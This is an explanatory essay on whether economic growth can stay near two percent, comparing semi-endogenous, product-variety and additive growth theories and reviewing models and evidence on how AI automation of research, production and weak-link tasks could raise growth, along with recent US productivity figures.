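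Every source of growth in the table except population growth has a limit. People can spend only so many years in school, and the gains from removing barriers end once talent is well allocated. In the United States, the schooling of new generations has hardly risen since the 1990s. Jones calculates that growth would eventually fall to about 0.3 percent a year if all the temporary sources stopped.

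Even that may be too high. Women in high-income countries now have 1.7 children on average, but a stable population needs slightly more than two. If the number of people looking for ideas began to shrink, growth in living standards would eventually end.

The fall would be gradual. Jones calculated in 2002 that if the share of workers in research had stopped rising in 1950, TFP fifty years later would have been between 17 and 32 percent below its trend, depending on how much researchers duplicate one another's work. That share may also be far from its limit, since official statistics counted less than 1 percent of the labour force as researchers when Jones wrote.

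New sources of growth have replaced old ones before. The economic historian Paul David found that much of nineteenth-century American growth came from a rising rate of investment in physical capital. That rise ended, but growth did not slow, because education and research took its place. On this reading, growth has been steady because several temporary sources happened to follow one another. Jones thinks the next could be the growing number of researchers in China and India, more women becoming inventors (they were only 12 percent of inventors on US patents in 2020), or AI that does some of the work of researchers. Without such additions, he expects growth to fall considerably.

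### Growth from more kinds of product

The main rival is the product-variety theory of the late 1990s, in which extra researchers spread out over extra products. It keeps φ at 1. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, write it in a form equivalent to

g_A = θ × (S/Q)^λ

where Q is the number of products, which in the long run grows with the population or the economy. Growth stays constant as long as the country spends a constant share of its resources on research. A higher share raises growth permanently, and slower population growth need not reduce it. Economists call such models fully endogenous.

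Ha and Howitt argue that the US record supports this theory. Growth in the number of researchers fell after 1953 to less than a third of its earlier rate, yet they find no lasting fall in TFP growth. R&D spending stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of GDP from 1957 to 2000. They also tested whether pairs of rising series stay close to each other over time, a property called cointegration. R&D and GDP were cointegrated, as the product-variety theory predicts, but TFP and research effort were not. In forecasts, the semi-endogenous model repeatedly predicted a decline in TFP growth that had not occurred by 2000.

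Whether the research share is steady depends on what one counts as research. Investment in intellectual property, the broader measure that Bloom and colleagues used, rose from around 1 percent of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6 percent in recent years. Jones pointed out in 2002 that spending on space and defence increased American research between 1955 and 1975. Without those two categories, the research share rises more steadily. The theory also needs the number of products, Q, to grow exactly as fast as the number of researchers. If Q grew slightly more slowly, research effort per product would rise and growth would accelerate without end.

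Later tests have found support for both theories. Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reviewed 17 studies and found much support for the product-variety theory, but concluded that every study had at least one serious weakness. Some measured knowledge by patents, for example, and others filled gaps in the R&D data by interpolation. Herzer's own tests, on the United States and 19 other rich countries from 1980 to 2014, strongly supported semi-endogenous growth. *Accounting for Productivity Growth* reports support for semi-endogenous growth among manufacturing industries in rich countries, but for the product-variety theory in a broader set of countries and in South African manufacturing.

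Two other kinds of evidence weigh against the product-variety theory. Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity within single products, where the theory predicts it should be constant. And although Ha and Howitt found no decline in TFP growth, one has happened since. TFP growth in American private business fell from 1.1 percent a year in 1990–2003 to 0.6 percent in 2003–2022, while investment in intellectual property remained a large share of GDP. The semi-endogenous model can explain this decline by slower growth in the number of American researchers, which fell from 3.2 percent a year in 1981–2002 to 2.1 percent in 2002–2014. The timing could still be a coincidence, since the financial crisis happened in the same period.

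### Growth by constant amounts

A more radical alternative is that TFP rises by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, as Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth*. The amount changed in the late 1600s, in the early 1800s and around 1930, but stayed the same between those dates.

If US TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. Its growth rate was therefore 2.5 percent at first, but only 1 percent sixty years later, when TFP had reached 2.5. At that pace, TFP would take another century to double. Firms add capital as TFP rises, so income per person rises by a larger amount each year than the year before, although its percentage growth still falls towards zero. On this view, nothing went wrong after 1973, and economists were surprised only because they expected constant percentage growth.

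In *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon tested this on US data from 1890 to 2022. They gave the additive model an initial weight of only 10 percent, then adjusted it according to how well each model had forecast TFP ten years ahead. The evidence was inconclusive until the 1960s, but from about 1980 the weight on the additive model was close to 100 percent. Its typical forecast error was about a third smaller than that of the exponential model. The additive model still forecast better when the researchers let the size of yearly fluctuations change over time, and when they compared only the central forecasts. They checked this because the model implies that fluctuations shrink relative to TFP, which could have given it an unfair advantage. It also did better in most of the 23 countries they examined.

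In *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2016) compared linear and exponential models of GDP per person in 18 rich countries from 1960 to 2013. Their results cast similar doubt on exponential growth in income itself.

These results are strong evidence against projecting growth forward from the post-war decades at a constant percentage rate. They are weaker evidence against semi-endogenous theory, which also predicts that growth slows when research effort grows more slowly. The exponential model in the 2026 tests lets its growth rate drift but has no variable for research effort, so the tests do not compare the additive model with Jones's.

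The additive model also doesn't explain why research effort has grown without raising the yearly addition to TFP. Callum Jones and colleagues suggest that φ is close to zero for the whole economy. If φ is zero, the yearly addition should grow whenever research effort does, but they find that it has stayed roughly the same for 90 years. They acknowledge that their model does not explain this.

The model also doesn't predict when the yearly addition will change. It can keep growth near 2 percent over the whole record since 1870 only if the addition jumps around 1930. With TFP in 1890 set to 1, the estimated addition rose from about 0.02 a year before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950, an increase that a forecaster using the model in 1929 would have missed.

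## Whether AI could raise growth above two percent

Most of the economy came to use electricity, the combustion engine and the computer, but none of these general-purpose technologies visibly changed the long-run growth rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) offers two interpretations. The first is that AI is the next technology in the series, and growth will stay near 2 percent. The second is that the earlier technologies kept growth at 2 percent when it would otherwise have slowed.

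Jones calls the second reading pessimistic, because AI may then be only the latest great idea that keeps growth going for a while longer. But if growth would otherwise fall to 1 percent, AI that held it at 2 percent would be doubling the growth rate. And if the growth rate depends on how much the newest technologies contribute, a technology that contributed more than computers did could push it above 2 percent. The main reason to think AI might do so is that it could take over research itself. Earlier inventions took over only part of researchers' work, as computers did with calculation.

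### If machines do the research

In semi-endogenous theory, long-run growth depends on population growth because only people look for ideas. A richer country can pay its researchers more, but that doesn't give it more people. If machines can do research, it can use its higher output to buy more of them, and the ideas they produce raise output again. Jones and Tonetti list Davidson (2021) and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) among those who raised the possibility of explosive growth from AI that automates both research and production. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek work out when this feedback is strong enough to cause explosive growth.

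In the theory, TFP grows at a rate proportional to S^λ / A^(1−φ), where S is research effort and A is the stock of ideas. If machines do the research, S grows with the capital stock, which in turn grows with output. In the simplest version, output is proportional to A × L, where L is the labour force. Putting A × L in place of S gives

g_A ∝ L^λ × A^λ / A^(1−φ)

The stock of ideas, A, now appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A larger stock makes further percentage gains harder, but it also allows more research. If λ is greater than 1 − φ, the second effect is stronger, and growth accelerates without limit even with a constant population. If λ is smaller, lasting growth still needs a growing population.

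Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the whole economy imply that λ is only a third of 1 − φ. Automating research alone would then raise the long-run growth rate of A from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, without causing explosive growth. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, the growth rate of A would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

Growth could be much faster for a time, while large amounts of capital go into research. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' combined computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years.

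The ratio of λ to 1 − φ may also be higher for machines than for people. Adjusting for the falling ability of human researchers, as Ekerdt and Wu do, raises it to about three-fifths, and a company could avoid that decline by running many copies of its best model. The ratio is about 5 for computer chips and seems to be above 1 for AI software. But the chip and software figures assume that discoveries in other fields did not help, and research may need information that only experiments and ordinary production can supply, so even a very large number of AI researchers might have to wait for it.

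In some fully endogenous models, more research capacity does not raise growth, because a shortage of researchers is not what limits it. An inventor earns profits only until somebody invents something better. If inventions arrive faster, each one earns profits for a shorter time, so firms have less reason to invest in the next.

The effect of automating production is more certain. If machines can do all the work of building machines, capital no longer needs workers to go with it, and growth speeds up even if people still do the research. Scarce land and minerals would slow this growth, but Trammell and Korinek put natural resources at less than 5 percent of income. In their example, automation raises capital's share of income from 33 to 95 percent, and the rest goes to land. If TFP grows by 1 percent a year, output growth rises from 1.5 to 20 percent a year.

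If machines did all the research, growth could become explosive even if people still did some of the work in production. If output depends on capital and labour in the standard way, the estimates of Bloom and colleagues imply that this would happen once capital's share of income passed two-thirds. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share at 42 percent in 2023.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti accept the feedback loop but expect it to work slowly, because production consists of many essential tasks and the ones done worst limit total output. Economists call these tasks weak links. For example, the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, however good its other parts were.

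Jones and Tonetti write total output Y as a combination of the outputs of all tasks, Yᵢ:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below one, the exponent inside the sum is negative, so a task with infinite output adds zero to the sum instead of infinity. Now suppose that some group of tasks has a share s of all costs. In a competitive economy it also has a share s of the sum. Making those tasks infinitely productive removes that share and leaves 1 − s, so output rises by a factor of

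(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table gives the resulting rise in GDP for several values of σ.

| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| A third of GDP | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of GDP | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Unlimited free software would therefore make the country about 2 percent richer if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns half of labour income, which makes it a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, the gain from unlimited cognitive work is 19 percent (their draft of March 2026 prints the factor as 1.18, but the formula gives 1.19). According to the blog Conversable Economist, the version of Jones's essay published in summer 2026 treats cognitive labour as half of inputs and also finds that replacing all of it raises GDP by 19 percent. That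 result fits a σ of 0.2.

These are one-time gains. The formula leaves out new ideas and extra investment, and it holds the output of other tasks fixed, although many of the accountants and programmers replaced by AI would presumably find other work. So 19 percent is too low an estimate of the gain if AI took over all cognitive work. Still, the formula shows that infinite productivity in a third of the economy need not make total output infinite.

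The results depend heavily on σ, and Jones and Tonetti have some evidence that it is low. Most studies find an elasticity between capital and labour of less than one, with an average of 0.3 in one review and values of 0.4 to 0.7 in more recent work. In Jones and Tonetti's model, these estimates are an upper limit on σ. The share of income that goes to computers also fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even as computing power multiplied. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen. But this evidence comes from machines that could do only some tasks, so it is less informative about machines that could do nearly all of them.

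### Two simulations of future growth

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti first had to measure past automation. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over by each decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over an average of 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87 percent of the TFP growth since then would have been lost, because weak links soon limit the gains from better machines when the set of automated tasks is fixed.

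Their model then lets automation speed up the discovery of ideas, and ideas speed up automation. The March 2026 draft has two simulations:

- If past automation continues, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers do. Growth in income per person reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075.
- If all machines improve as they have in the computer industry, the gap is 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2 percent and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

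Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer applies. In newer results from Jones's slides of 1 May 2026, growth under the second scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040.

Jones and Tonetti also consider what happens if machines can never do some tasks. If 5 percent of tasks always need people and machines become infinitely good at the rest, output rises about 3.6-fold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3. Growth then falls to the rate at which people improve at the tasks they still do, which is 0.5 percent a year in the simulations. But in the first simulation, the tasks that machines can never do make no visible difference for 75 years, so several decades of data would not reveal whether full automation was possible.

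In their baseline case, where the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero, whether growth explodes depends on a number they call Φ, which measures the strength of the feedback loop. Suppose output rises by 1 percent and research spending rises with it. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that the stock of ideas would eventually grow by a third of a percent. In the first simulation, each extra percent of ideas raises output by about 2.85 percent, including the effects of further automation and investment. The original 1 percent therefore leads to another 0.95 percent, so Φ is 0.95 and each round of the loop is slightly smaller than the last. In the second simulation, Φ is 2.06, so each round is about twice as large as the one before and growth explodes.

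When Φ is below one, the long-run growth rate of income per person is

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. With n at 1 percent and Φ at 0.95, that comes to 19 percent a year, although the economy approaches this rate very slowly. With a constant population it comes to zero. Below the threshold, then, population still limits growth in the end.

I would not read much into the 19 percent. 

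Φ is so close to one that small errors in it would greatly change the forecast of long-run growth, and it depends on a language model's estimate of past automation. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the draft's shortcut formula would put Φ at about 0.57 and long-run growth at 1.3 percent a year. If Φ were slightly above one, growth would explode. The forecasts for the next few decades are less sensitive to Φ because growth in the first simulation moves away from 2 percent gradually.

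### How soon machines could do the remaining tasks

Critics of the model mostly accept its arithmetic but dispute how long the weak links will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responds to an earlier draft, in which AI raised output by only 4 percent by 2040. Coey points out that ideas in the model improve all tasks together, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. It takes its values of λ and φ from the past, although AI might change them by helping scientists combine earlier work or choose better experiments.

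Coey also suggests that the model include "digital workers", a kind of labour that grows through investment. This would weaken the main limit on growth, the slow improvement of human labour. Coey concedes that such changes are much easier to suggest than to build into a working model, and does not estimate how much they would add to growth.

In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the faster of Jones's two scenarios. Jones and Tonetti list rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and caring for a confused patient at night among the tasks that people will probably still do for decades. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots by about 2030, and so thinks machines will by then be better than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The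 blogger takes the slower scenario to imply that such robots arrive in the 2040s or later.

Most of this gap comes from different assumptions about when machines will be able to do the remaining human tasks, especially physical ones. A low σ holds growth back only while people still do some of the essential work. Bayesian Investor argues for an early date because the research group METR has found that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks on their own, and because robots have become more dexterous. METR's results are good evidence about cognitive work. Extending them to the work of electricians and nurses is a forecast, and it requires factories to build very large numbers of robots within a few years of the first good one.

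Other limits would remain even then. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one, and Conversable Economist mentions land, natural resources and the pace of organisational and political change. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth will accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He points out that self-driving cars first completed a desert race in 2005 and are still spreading more than 20 years later.

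### Productivity since 2022

American productivity growth has already sped up. In an August 2026 review for the Economic Innovation Group, the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson found that output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. If the faster rate lasted a decade, GDP per person would end up 7 percent higher than at the 2010s rate. Productivity grew faster still in the boom of 1995–2004, at nearly 3 percent a year.

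The latest figures fit this pattern. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that it rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in that quarter alone, but single quarters are too erratic to show a trend. GDP per person rose by 1.8 percent over the same year. The two measures differ because GDP per person also depends on how much people work, and the productivity figures exclude government.

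Syverson doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, which began when investment in AI was still small. Americans had also been changing jobs and founding companies more often since the pandemic. AI may have contributed later, as investment and use grew. Industries that use more AI tended to have larger gains in their contribution to productivity growth, but the relationship is too weak to rule out chance. It is more than twice as strong without retail, where productivity rose sharply despite little use of AI, but Syverson warns against leaving out an industry just because it doesn't fit.

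Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) see a larger role for AI in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*. They find that growth in output per hour rose from 0.8 percent a year in 2012–2017 to 2.0 percent in 2017–2024, and attribute half of the increase to the production and use of software, including research on software. They start the second period in 2017 because Google researchers published the design behind today's language models that year. But most software in those years was not AI, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so their calculation is good evidence for the effect of software in general but much weaker evidence for the effect of AI. They also use an unusually slow period as the baseline, which makes the acceleration look larger than Syverson's.

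Official statistics could also lag behind the effects of AI. Companies that adopt a new technology spend time retraining staff and reorganising work. National accounts include the cost of this work but mostly omit the know-how it creates, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later. Syverson and two co-authors found that for earlier technologies, productivity could be understated for more than a decade. It is therefore hard to conclude from weak productivity growth that AI has had no effect, but the possible delay is not evidence that the effect is large.

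AI output has grown far faster than GDP. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that AI computing in the United States added about $250 billion of value in 2025, roughly the revenue of the scheduled airlines. Spending on that computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. Adjusted for quality, AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year, because its price at a given level of performance fell by about 94 percent a year.

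Little of this appears in GDP. Businesses use much AI output to make other products, and GDP counts only the final product. Falling prices also keep the dollar value of AI output small, and official price indexes do not fully reflect the improvement in quality. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all of that improvement had passed into final goods and services, it would have added 2 percentage points to real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. They present these figures as an upper bound and do not claim that GDP growth is now badly mismeasured. A model that scores twice as well on a benchmark may be worth much less than twice as much to the company using it.

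Computers followed the same pattern for decades. Their performance rose enormously and their prices collapsed, while their share of GDP stayed modest. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could break this pattern if it begins to replace workers on a large scale. Buyers would then compare its price with a wage rather than the price of last year's model. The price might fall more slowly, and growth in AI output would show up much more directly in GDP.
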